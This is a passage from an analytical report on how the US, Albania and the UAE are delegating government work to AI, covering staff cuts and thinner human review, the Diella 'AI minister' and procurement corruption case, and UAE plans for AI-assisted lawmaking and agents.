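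Lynch also said that AI had saved GSA about 900,000 working hours. Automation accounted for 400,000, and the rest came from employees reporting processes that the agency could streamline or eliminate with AI. At 2,080 hours a year, the total equals about 430 full-time jobs, while GSA lost about 4,900 employees. If all the savings fall within one year, they would cover about 9 percent of the lost labor, or 4 percent counting only the automation. This is GSA's own unaudited estimate, and it includes no figure for mistakes or time spent correcting them. Even so, it implies that colleagues or contractors took over most of the departed employees' work, or that nobody did it.

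Anthony Jancso, the cofounder of a government technology startup and an early recruiter for DOGE, made a much larger claim in April 2025. In a job advertisement that WIRED reviewed, posted in a chat group for former employees of the data company Palantir, he wrote that his team had identified more than 300 roles with "almost full-process standardization", and that automating them could free at least 70,000 full-time employees for "higher-impact work" within a year. Some readers replied with clown emojis, according to the copy of *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents* on Reader Supported News.

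Jancso was hiring people to design the benchmarks as well as deploy the agents, so he made his forecast before the project had its own tests of what agents could do in those jobs. A standardized process can also be hard to automate. A benefits form may look the same every time, but the difficult part is deciding whether to believe the applicant's answers. GSA's figures are the closest thing to a measured result from the government, but they cover only one agency and are far below 70,000 jobs.

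### Was AI the official reason for the cuts?

Trump said he was cutting staff because the government was bloated and inefficient. GAO lists reorganization, reduced funding and reduced workload as the grounds for a formal layoff. OPM attributes the fall in staff to the hiring freeze, early retirement incentives, layoffs and deferred resignation. None of these explanations includes AI. An agency could argue that AI had reduced its workload, but would have to defend that claim if employees challenged the layoff.

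The idea that AI justified the cuts comes mainly from remarks like Shedd's and from an unnamed official quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI and Civil Service Purges*. The official, who had been tracking DOGE's team, told the Washington Post that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". Some of the people making the cuts may well have believed that AI justified them, and this may have made them less worried about the consequences. But the administration hardly needed AI as a pretext, because it said openly that it wanted a smaller government.

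### How fewer staff can turn assistance into delegation

Staff cuts made for reasons unrelated to AI can still change who has effective authority. When some of the officials who check a model's drafts leave, the rest have less time to check each draft.

The housing department, where DOGE tried out its tool for repealing regulations, lost 30 percent of its staff between December 2024 and January 2026. If reviewers left at the same rate and the number of drafts stayed the same, a reviewer who used to have 13 minutes per draft would have nine. If the software also doubled the number of drafts, that would fall to four and a half minutes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this corresponds to a lower chance that the boss is informed. If officials could properly check 60 percent of the outputs before, having 30 percent less time would reduce that to 42 percent. The share accepted without a proper check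 would rise from 40 to 58 percent without anyone deciding to delegate more.

Time also does little to help a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Akram (2026) argues in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size. Figures by occupation partly support this. The Partnership for Public Service found that the number of tax examiners, tax specialists and revenue officers fell by nearly a third between September 2024 and January 2026, and food inspection staff fell by more than half.

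The staff losses fell heavily on newcomers. Pew Research Center found that the share of federal employees with less than two years' experience dropped from 16.2 to 10.3 percent during 2025. The average remaining employee may therefore now know more. Many offices will lose expertise later, when experienced staff retire and there are few trained people to replace them.

An agency can also run out of people who can do the task without the software. In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, Haddad (2026) analyzed OPM data for January to August 2026 and found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had hired six claims examiners, who decide veterans' disability claims, compared with about 1,000 in the same months of a normal year. About 2,600 examiners had left since January 2025. The IRS had hired one revenue agent, compared with the usual 370 or so.

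Haddad's figures show that fewer people are deciding these cases, but not that AI is deciding them instead. If such an agency did adopt a model, its remaining examiners would find it hard to reject the output. They could legally reject a draft, but nobody would be free to work through the case again, so the veteran would have to wait. The agency would also struggle to spare examiners to test the model by deciding a sample of cases without it.

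The evidence that staff cuts lead agencies to delegate decisions to AI is indirect. Staff numbers have fallen and the use of AI has risen, and the food stamp experiment showed that caseworkers often follow wrong suggestions. No published study has measured whether federal reviewers check AI output less carefully since the cuts. The Transportation Department is the closest example, because it lost lawyers before it planned to draft rules with Gemini, but it has not published how long its lawyers spend on a draft. An agency could test the idea by comparing the time staff spend on each output and the rate of corrections before and after it lost staff. Some short-staffed agencies will let work pile up or stop doing it instead of delegating it to AI.

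Early in 2025 the administration reinstated some of the medical device staff it had dismissed from the Food and Drug Administration weeks before. It also reversed some dismissals of nuclear safety personnel. These reversals are good evidence that agencies had lost people they could not do without, and they count against the claim that AI was ready to take over those jobs.

Agencies have since replaced few of the employees who took deferred resignation. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis that OPM disputes. OPM countered that, by the same analysis, around 85 percent of those who took the offer had not been replaced. The figures are compatible, since 20,600 is about 15 percent of the 141,084 people OPM counts as having accepted deferred resignation.

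Hiring a replacement restores some of the time for review, but the replacement may lack the former employee's knowledge. GAO could not determine how many of the people hired in 2025 were former employees. At the IRS, 821 of the 822 tax examiners hired in the first eight months of 2026 were on temporary or fixed-term appointments, so many may leave before they learn enough to overrule the software.

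## Albania's AI minister: an office and its powers

In September 2025, Albania gave a chatbot, Diella, the title of minister before the chatbot had played any part in a public tender. American agencies, by contrast, let AI influence decisions without giving it any office. By mid-November 2026 Diella still had the title, and no published record identified a tender that it had decided.

### From portal assistant to cabinet

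AKSHI, the agency that runs the Albanian state's digital systems, launched Diella on 19 January 2025 on e-Albania, the portal where citizens apply for official documents and other services. Diella answers questions in text or speech and points people to the right service. It appears on screen as a woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. Microsoft provides Diella's language models, which OpenAI developed, and AKSHI writes the scripts that steer the answers.

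By mid-2025 the government credited Diella with helping to deliver more than 36,000 documents and nearly 1,000 services. That September, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) gave a total of about 1 million "digital inquiries and documents". Both figures could be right if most of the million were questions. But both come from the government, which runs the portal. No audit of either has been published, and neither shows how many people got a correct answer. The portal's older software still produced the documents. Diella helped people find the right form, and doing that well is little evidence that a chatbot can judge competing bids for a highway.

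Prime Minister Edi Rama announced Diella's promotion at a Socialist Party assembly on 11 September 2025 and promised that it would award every tender. The government has since used the title Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

### Who the decree made responsible

In Albania, the president appoints ministers by decree on the prime minister's proposal, and parliament votes on the government. A party assembly can't appoint them. President Bajram Begaj's decree naming Rama prime minister included a clause on a "Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence". As AI World quotes it, the prime minister "also exercises the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of this virtual minister. Most accounts place the clause in Article 2, although Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) puts it in Article 3. DW reported that the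 16-member cabinet Begaj approved on 15 September did not include Diella.

The clause gives Rama a responsibility but doesn't give Diella any power. An Albanian minister can issue orders and votes in the Council of Ministers, the cabinet, but the decree doesn't provide for Diella to do either. Legally, Rama became answerable for a software project. That could be useful, since it leaves him less room to blame the software for a bad result. One Facebook user quoted in Tirana Times expected the opposite: "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

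Diella seems ineligible to be a full minister. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), the constitution requires a minister to be a citizen, over 18 and mentally competent. DW interprets Article 100, on the Council of Ministers, as admitting only natural persons who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that the idea of an AI minister "has no basis in Albania's constitution".

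The government replied on 18 September, when Rama had a three-minute video played in parliament. The script had the avatar argue that the constitution speaks of duties and accountability and "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". It also had the avatar concede that it did not meet one of the requirements, with the line "True I have no citizenship". When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to an Associated Press report published by CP24, *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

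The opposition Democratic Party objected at once. Gazment Bardhi, who leads its members of parliament, wrote on Facebook that the prime minister's "buffoonery cannot be turned into legal acts" of the state, according to Website Planet. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that the party's leader, Sali Berisha, said the party would urgently take Begaj's decree to the Constitutional Court. No ruling had become public by November 2026, and it is unclear whether the party ever filed the case.

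A ruling might have changed little. If the court had struck down the clause, Diella would have lost its title, but AKSHI could have kept developing the software. If the court had upheld it, Diella would still have had no legal power to award contracts, because procurement law gives that power to the public bodies doing the buying. Parliament didn't give Diella that power either. It approved the government's program on 18 September, with 82 of its 140 members in favor and the opposition boycotting the vote, and there is no report of a separate vote on Diella.

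### Where AI would act in a tender

A tender involves many decisions besides the choice of a winner. Officials first decide what to buy and how to score the bids, then decide which firms may compete and set the maximum price. After the bids arrive, officials check the documents, evaluate the valid bids and award the contract. A losing firm can complain to Albania's Public Procurement Commission and then go to court.

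Corruption can occur at any of these points, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Guidelines on the adoption and use of tech to combat corruption* (2025). Officials can exaggerate what they need or write criteria that exclude most competitors. Firms can submit fake bids, agree among themselves who will win, or pressure others not to bid.

Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, has given the most specific account of what Diella would do. It would draft contract terms, specify eligibility criteria, set price limits and verify documents, with human experts signing off at each stage, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. Jakes reported a fifth task in the New York Times in January 2026. Diella would "soon" summarize firms' applications to assess which bidder was best qualified, according to the report's Albanian republication, *Diella's creators accused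 of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*.

| Stage | One way to rig it | Role that officials or the press have described for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Describe a product that only one firm sells | Draft the terms |
| Eligibility | Demand experience that only one firm has | Specify the criteria |
| Price limit | Set it far above the market price | Set the limit |
| Document check | Excuse one firm's missing paper and reject another's | Verify the documents |
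| Evaluation | Give the favorite extra points for quality | Summarize bids and compare bidders |
| Award | Ignore the ranking | Make the award, in Rama's original promise |
| Appeal | Threaten the loser until it withdraws | None |

Kaso's list does not include awarding contracts. If his experts check each draft, Diella would only assist under his plan. MIR Online describes Diella's promotion as a leap from helper to decision-maker, which fits Rama's speech better than the plan of the agency building the system.

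The early stages can still decide who wins. Suppose two firms bid to supply a hospital with patient monitors. Firm A asks for €1 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, while Firm B asks for €1.1 million and scores 90. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price and the other gets proportionally fewer, so B gets about 91. A wins by 94 points to about 91 if price counts for 80 percent of the total, but B wins by about 91 to 88 if price counts for 60 percent. Someone who knew roughly what each firm would offer could pick the winner by choosing the weights, months before any bid arrived.

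An AI system that drafted those terms could therefore have a large influence on awards without making the awards itself. The extent of that influence would depend on the experts who sign off. Nobody has published how many drafts each expert would handle, how long they would have or what they would see besides the draft. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers often followed a chatbot's wrong suggestions, which suggests that the experts' signatures alone would be weak assurance.

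Delegation could well begin with the document check, the most routine job on Kaso's list. Rejecting an expired tax certificate only requires applying a fixed rule, but other documents need judgment. A tender may require firms to have completed "similar" projects, and somebody has to decide whether a clinic is similar to a hospital. A language model would be eliminating a bidder if it classified the two as dissimilar and an overworked official approved the result without reading it.

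A firm excluded from a tender would want to know whom to challenge. MIR Online asks whether the prime minister, the supervising official or the software's supplier would be accountable to a losing bidder, and notes that the government hasn't fully explained this. The existing complaints procedure would presumably still apply, but to use it well, the firm would need the real reason for its exclusion, which the model's own explanation may not give.

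### What became of the promise

In October 2025, a month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Three months later, Jakes reported that in practice Diella helped citizens apply for services online, and that its work on tenders was still to come. In August 2026, the details of how Diella would oversee tenders were not yet fully public, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

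Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj said the government aimed to include AI in procurement by the autumn of the following year. She was speaking when the state's central purchasing body signed a six-month support agreement with UNOPS, the UN agency for projects and procurement. The government's announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, is undated. Ibrahimaj has held the economy and innovation post since September 2025, so she meant autumn 2026 if she spoke in late 2025, or autumn 2027 if she spoke in 2026. The system was still unfinished in November 2026, when the earlier deadline had nearly passed. The later deadline would fall two years after Diella's appointment.

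In October 2026 parliament amended the procurement law. The Public Procurement Bureau, which supervises tenders, may now use AI-based tools to monitor procedures, spot risks early and prevent abuse, according to the finance ministry's summary on the news site Albeu. The summary doesn't mention Diella or any power for an AI system to evaluate bids or award contracts. Monitoring is a more modest job than the one Rama promised, and probably a more suitable one. Software that compares thousands of tenders may detect that the same three firms take turns winning, which an official handling a single tender could easily miss. A false alarm wastes some of an inspector's time, which is less harmful than wrongly denying a firm a contract.

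Another amendment now requires buyers to judge bids by the best ratio of price to quality, which may give AI more to do later. Unlike comparing prices, judging quality takes more than arithmetic, so the reform creates more decisions that a language model could take over or a corrupt official could abuse.

In November the government presented a plan for state institutions to buy through a specialized central body. AI would analyze risk and prepare documents, Albeu reported. Firms would no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid, because Diella would manage a virtual file on each business. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* described a video message in which Diella "presented" the new model. The virtual files could save firms a lot of trouble, but one wrong entry could count against a firm in every tender it entered.

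At the same presentation, Rama promised a second AI system, Gjoni, that would focus on a range of procurement processes. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* describes it as a virtual assistant that will join Diella. Rama was confident that the two together would have "much greater control over the process". He also said the process would be "manually auditable", so that losing firms could check every page themselves. Albeu quotes him admitting that this was "contrary to what was said at the beginning" and saying that "the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen".

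Rama's statement is the clearest retreat from the original promise, though a smaller one than it may appear. A firm that audits a tender does so after the result, which is too late to count as human review. A process could be fully open to inspection and still leave the decision to the software whenever nobody complained. The statement allows for both that and a system in which officials decide everything, and Rama still hasn't said which he intends.

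In a December 2025 analysis that Jakes quotes, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Diella had improved "the efficiency and impartiality" of the government's procurement decisions. This is hard to believe, because Jakes also reports that the tender functions did not exist yet. Without an example of a tender that went differently, the claim seems to describe what Diella was meant to do.

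Jakes also writes that nobody can measure how far Diella has reduced corruption, because its purpose is to prevent corruption rather than detect it. This seems too pessimistic. Researchers can't count bribes that nobody paid, but the number of firms bidding for each contract and the gap between the winning price and the limit both usually rise when competition is real. The government could publish these figures for tenders with and without AI once some tenders have used it. The first of the five questions for judging delegation is whether a system is in use on real decisions. Diella is not yet in use on real tender decisions, so the delegation of tenders is planned but so far symbolic.

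### The case against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 an Albanian court placed two officials of AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella, under house arrest, and six other people were subject to arrest warrants or lesser measures, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organized crime, known as SPAK, suspect the two officials, director general Mirlinda Karçanaj and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's own tenders. The prosecutors allege that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, led the group. Both evaded arrest at the time.

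The alleged scheme covers 19 tenders with a combined price limit of about 5.9 billion lek (€59 million), according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors say the group chose winners in advance, inflated contract values, and used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints. They suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, bne IntelliNews reports, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

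These remain allegations, and by mid-August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone, the step that would send the case to trial. They had not charged either official in January, but by mid-August they had charged both with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organization. French police arrested Beqiraj on 24 July, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Albanian police arrested Agasi, the last fugitive in the case, on 26 August. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested.

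Charter 97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister*, citing the Washington Post, names the director as Elira Kana rather than Karçanaj and values the contracts at about €7.4 million. Karçanaj is almost certainly right, since Albanian reports use it consistently, including a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation in Tirana Times. The lower figure may cover only some of the contracts.

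Another story, that police had arrested Diella itself for taking a bribe, was satire. Rude Vulture's *No, Albania’s AI Minister Wasn’t Suspended for Taking Crypto Bribes* traces it to Newsbar, a Croatian humor site, which wrote that the minister had accepted 14 bitcoin to rig a motorway tender. Several Ukrainian outlets ran the story without saying that it was satire. Pravda Albania, part of a network that published it in several languages, did the same, and Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house, repeated it to Vladimir Putin as a warning about AI, according to Tirana Times.

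The real case doesn't show that Diella is corrupt either. Diella's development was not among the tenders under suspicion, according to bne IntelliNews. The allegations are more useful as a test of the plan, because they describe how people may have rigged Albanian tenders. Software with good data on market prices might have flagged an inflated price limit, and a monitoring tool might have flagged that a small circle of firms kept winning. AI could have done little about a threat made in person. When a frightened competitor withdraws a complaint, the complaint looks unfounded in the files. Some of the contracts were also state secrets, which the government might well keep out of any system open to public audit.

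The alleged threats targeted the complaints procedure, which seems to be one of the better protections against corruption. A World Bank survey of 34,000 companies in 88 countries, cited by the Open Contracting Partnership, found more competition and fewer, smaller kickbacks in places with transparent procurement, independent complaints procedures and outside audits. Better-governed countries tend to have all three, so the survey can't establish which one accounts for the difference. Still, protecting firms that complain might improve Albanian tenders more than a better AI model would. The October 2026 amendments revised appeal fees, with the stated aim of keeping legal protection accessible, but the ministry's summary doesn't give the new amounts.

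AKSHI runs Diella and answers to the prime minister's office. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) points out that no parliamentary committee or other body outside the executive oversees it. At the debut in parliament, opposition members claimed that the government would use Diella to hide corruption but didn't explain how. Kayser-Bril suggests in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a person with access to the software could rig a tender by altering the code or training data to favor a bidder, perhaps without leaving a trace. Rigging a tender is usually riskier because officials and firms have to collude, and someone may talk or leave evidence. Nobody has accused AKSHI's staff of tampering with Diella, but if it did award tenders, a fair result would depend on the honesty of the people who maintained it.

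Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in Balkan law at King's College London, is more hopeful about the case. He told the New York Times that the government had not interfered in the investigation, and that the exposure of the suspects showed it accepted that corruption was a problem. The case certainly reflects well on the prosecutors. EU officials reported in November 2025 that SPAK, which dates from 2019, had produced positive results against high-level corruption, but no comparable assessment of Diella exists.

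### Reform or theater

Reformers point first to the small bribes that Albanians used to pay for a document or an appointment. A citizen who applies online doesn't meet the clerk who might ask for one. Rama told the New York Times that fair dealing is hard "in a country where people are related", and even a fairly simple system can help by putting some distance between officials and the public. The benefit is real, but it comes mostly from e-Albania, which moved services online years before Diella. The chatbot adds help for people who can't navigate the portal.

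Albania also set a good precedent in procurement when it launched an electronic tendering system in the mid-2000s. According to Verfassungsblog, the system won praise for spreading contracts among more firms and making the process more transparent. It worked without an avatar, by letting more people see tenders, and Rama's promise of manual audits in 2026 relies on the same idea.

The other main argument is membership of the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030. Candidates must show progress against corruption and align their laws with the EU's. In 2023 Rama said Albania had adopted only 500 of 3,484 European legal measures in ten years. Language models translate well and can find conflicts between laws, so they could speed up this work, with officials checking the results. This would relieve a real shortage of staff and wouldn't require giving AI the title of minister.

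The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't treat Diella's work on tenders as high-risk, although press accounts often say that it would classify Diella that way and require human oversight. The act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, but not choosing between firms that bid for a contract. European procurement law would constrain Diella more directly. It entitles losing bidders to reasons and to a review of the award, so an authority that relied on a system that couldn't give real reasons would run into trouble.

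Hoxhaj, who thinks the project is worth exploring, also describes it as Rama's way of "showing the world and the European Union" that he takes corruption seriously. Supporters and critics both see Diella partly as a message, but they disagree about whether it is anything more. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar rather than the government's program. The session of 18 September fits his description. It ended after 25 minutes of shouting and desk-banging, and the program passed without the usual debate.

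In October 2025 Rama added to the spectacle by announcing that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", matching the number of seats his Socialists won in the 140-seat parliament. These AI assistants would record parliamentary sessions and tell members what they had missed. He expected them to be working by the end of 2026, but by mid-November there was no public sign of a member using one. If they do appear, taking notes for politicians would be ordinary assistance.

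An earlier Romanian project is a discouraging comparison. In March 2023, Romania's prime minister introduced Ion, an "AI councilor" that was supposed to summarize what citizens wanted from the government. Kayser-Bril reports that Ion's live dialogue with the prime minister was staged and that its website stopped responding in early 2025. Diella has already done more than Ion, since people use it on the portal every day.

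Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes beyond the charge of theater and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The public evidence doesn't support this, since investigators have reported no link between the avatar and the suspect contracts. The evidence for theater is much stronger. Diella received the title 13 months before a law allowed the use of AI in procurement, and that law provides for monitoring rather than awarding contracts.

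Verfassungsblog recommends a rollout that is "methodical, not theatrical", with pilot projects, independent audits, published results and a public register of the state's AI systems. In a pilot for tenders, AKSHI could start by having the software rank old bids and comparing its choices with the actual awards. Agreement would not prove that the software chose well, because some of the old awards may have been rigged. Independent experts would therefore first have to score a sample of the bids again without knowing who had won.

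## The UAE's plans: AI in lawmaking and agents in half of government

The United Arab Emirates promised more than the other two governments, because its plans cover both how the state writes laws and how it carries them out. In late November 2026, 19 months after the Cabinet approved the lawmaking system, it was still under development, and the government had not named any law written with its help. Seven months into its plan to move half of government to AI agents, the government had launched a first group of agents, which it described mostly as helping staff.

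### Who makes federal law

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler and its own government. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority, and choose the president from among themselves. Under the constitution, the Cabinet drafts a federal law and sends it to the Federal National Council (FNC), a 40-member assembly. The Supreme Council must then approve the law and the president must sign it. The FNC can amend or reject a draft, but the president can issue the law over its objections if the Supreme Council agrees. When the Supreme Council is not in session, the president and the Cabinet can issue urgent laws by decree and ask the rulers to confirm them afterwards.

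The rulers appoint half of the FNC's members and decide who may vote for the other half. The FNC's role is largely advisory. At a July 2026 meeting, for example, ministers discussed its "recommendations" on traffic safety and university admissions, according to *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026), from the state news agency WAM.

The ministers at that meeting belong to a smaller council that reviews proposed legislation and advises the Cabinet. In April 2026 the prime minister renamed it the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development and put it in charge of expanding the use of AI across federal operations, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). The same ministers therefore promote AI in government and review the laws that AI may help draft.

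An American agency has to publish a proposed repeal and respond to public comments, and a court can strike the repeal down. In the UAE, the officials who prepare a draft for the Cabinet probably have the best chance of catching a mistake in it. Their careful review of an AI's work would therefore matter more than it would in a country where other institutions can stop a bad law.

### What the Regulatory Intelligence Office is building

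The Regulatory Intelligence Office belongs to the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, which prepares the Cabinet's business. Its planned system would link laws to court rulings and public services, so an official who wanted to change one clause could look up the procedures that depend on it. According to Dubai Media Office, the system would also follow new legislation abroad, look for gaps and contradictions in UAE law, and use large-scale data to track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy.

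Some of these tasks suit a language model much better than others. If a model's output lists two laws that set different deadlines for the same permit, a lawyer can confirm this in minutes by reading both clauses. Measuring a law's effects is much harder. If company registrations fall after the government raises a fee, the cause may be the fee, interest rates or a weak property market. A system that suggests amendments from daily data could easily mistake such coincidences for effects of the law.

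The government described a more ambitious version in January 2026, in a white paper written with the consulting firm PwC and Presight, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. The paper proposes a "Unified Regulatory Digital Twin", a live virtual copy of the country's rules that would simulate the effects of a proposed change, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The copy would also be linked to enforcement and the courts. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons, said businesses could expect the rules to change more often if the government carried out the proposal. That would be a real drawback, since a firm planning a ten-year investment may prefer a stable but mediocre rule to a better one that changes every year.

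Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister who heads the General Secretariat, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the model should take in reactions on social media and suggest changes to a law based on positive and negative comments. It should also communicate with the courts to check whether their rulings agree with the law, according to Khaleej Times' *الإمارات تُحدّث 90% من تشريعاتها في 4 سنوات*. Judges normally settle what a law means, so a Cabinet office that assessed their rulings could put pressure on them. The comparison could be harmless if the office used it to find badly worded laws that judges kept interpreting differently.

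### Who would approve the drafts

Officials have repeatedly said that people will make the decisions. When the General Secretariat presented the project to more than 120 federal and local leaders in May 2025, it said that human legislators would approve and issue regulations and that AI was "a supporting tool", according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). UAE Legislation's summary of the white paper also describes AI as an assistant to legislators, not a replacement for them. Al Hammadi said in Davos that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human", according to WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

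She also said that the model's outputs would have to be traceable to a legal basis, that the model could report violations but not impose penalties, and that officials could shut it down if it gave biased or harmful results. Traceability would help reviewers most, because they could look up the cited article. The limit on penalties narrows a plan from May 2025, when the General Secretariat spoke of "immediately enforcing" laws through direct connections to government databases, so that compliance would be automatic. A system that refuses to renew a permit because a database shows a violation has in effect imposed a penalty.

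All of these statements settle who has formal authority, but they don't specify how many drafts each lawyer would review or how much time the lawyer would have. *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025), by the Dubai firm BSA Law, recommended that the government legally require human review at each stage and record approvals. In later statements, officials promise human control but don't cite any rule that requires it.

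### What "70 percent faster" would take

The Cabinet promised to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster, which some reports misreported as a claim that AI would do 70 percent of the lawmaking. In May 2025 the General Secretariat spoke of shortening the process from months to weeks.

Suppose a law takes ten months, with four for research and drafting and six for consultation, ministerial review and approval. Software that did all the research and drafting instantly would save 40 percent of the time. To save 70 percent, the government would also have to cut the other six months to three. Unless research and drafting take up most of the process now, the claimed 70 percent is hard to reach without giving people less time to discuss and check the draft.

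The UAE could already change its laws quickly. Al Hammadi said the government had updated 90 percent of them in four years, before the new system existed. If a law passes in a few weeks in 2027, that would be weak evidence that AI sped up the process. A useful comparison would measure how long AI-assisted laws and similar laws drafted in the usual way took, and how many of each needed correcting within a year.

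In October 2026 ministers heard about regulatory intelligence projects "under development", according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026). In November Al Hammadi said the government hoped to open the system to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي*. The system would propose drafts for specialists to review. Officials may have used ordinary chatbots to write parts of recent laws, but nobody has published an example. For now, delegating legislation to AI is at most a plan, and officials describe the AI's planned role as assistance.

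### The AI adviser in the Cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the ministerial council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would support decisions, analyze them in real time and give technical advice, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*.

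The title is more modest than Diella's, since an adviser has no vote and signs nothing. It is also more plausible, because a language model can summarize a long policy paper or detect that a proposal conflicts with an earlier decision, and ministers could ignore it when it was wrong.

Almost nothing is public about what the system has done. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* says it has been deployed on all federal boards since January, and the newsletter had earlier mentioned successful trials with the Cabinet. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* says the system is an advisory member. Neither source gives an example of the system's advice. The official accounts of the Cabinet's April and May 2026 meetings name the senior members present and list the decisions in detail, but don't mention the system.

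Their silence is only weak evidence that the system is idle, because governments rarely publish the advice ministers receive. But the public also doesn't know which model the system uses, which papers it can read or whether any minister has changed a decision because of it. It is therefore unclear whether ministers use the system for assistance or its seat is only symbolic.

An adviser can also gain effective authority when the people it advises are short of time. On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet dealt with more than 20 policies, reports, laws and agreements in one meeting, ranging from cybersecurity to children's culture. A minister who read only the AI's summary of each would depend heavily on its choice of what to leave out. There is no evidence that this happened, and human staff have the same power when they write summaries.

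### From the target to the strategy

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed set the target of using agents in half of government within two years. He said the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the group that runs it. Over the two years, the government would judge ministers and directors general partly by how quickly they adopted the new systems.

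In May the Cabinet told every minister to lead a team on the project. The teams were to set their own targets and the indicators for measuring them. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, doesn't name the services. The Cabinet also approved training for 80,000 employees, the entire federal workforce by Al Gergawi's count.

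Two central bodies then set higher targets than the rest of the government. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75 percent of its operations, services and specialized functions to agentic AI, and the Presidential Court plans to convert 75 percent of its services. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* lists four stages for the ministry's plan, from assessing readiness and training staff to pilot projects and full use.

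In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents for strategy and policy. They discussed how to classify tasks under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). By September the government had finished the first phase, which consisted of training, surveying its services and tasks, and setting priorities, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). Ministries had submitted projects to start in the next phase.

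The government thus chose the 50 percent target before it finished surveying the work, so the target didn't come from an assessment of which decisions an agent could safely make. Political leaders often set targets this way to get a bureaucracy to act, and it may work.

The Cabinet approved the strategy on 25 November. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives its other targets, which include cutting the time for government operations by at least half and improving the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90 percent. The accuracy target needs a definition, because a ministry that gets 80 percent of its cases right can't become 90 percent more accurate, though it could cut its errors by 90 percent, from 20 in every 100 cases to two. Either way, it would first have to measure its current errors, and the government hasn't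 published such a measurement.

Federal bodies will build and run their agents on FedAI, which the Cabinet approved at the same meeting. Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء* lists 17 partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM, the Canadian AI company Cohere, and local firms such as G42, Presight and the telecoms company du. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, a deputy prime minister, said the goal was to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work.

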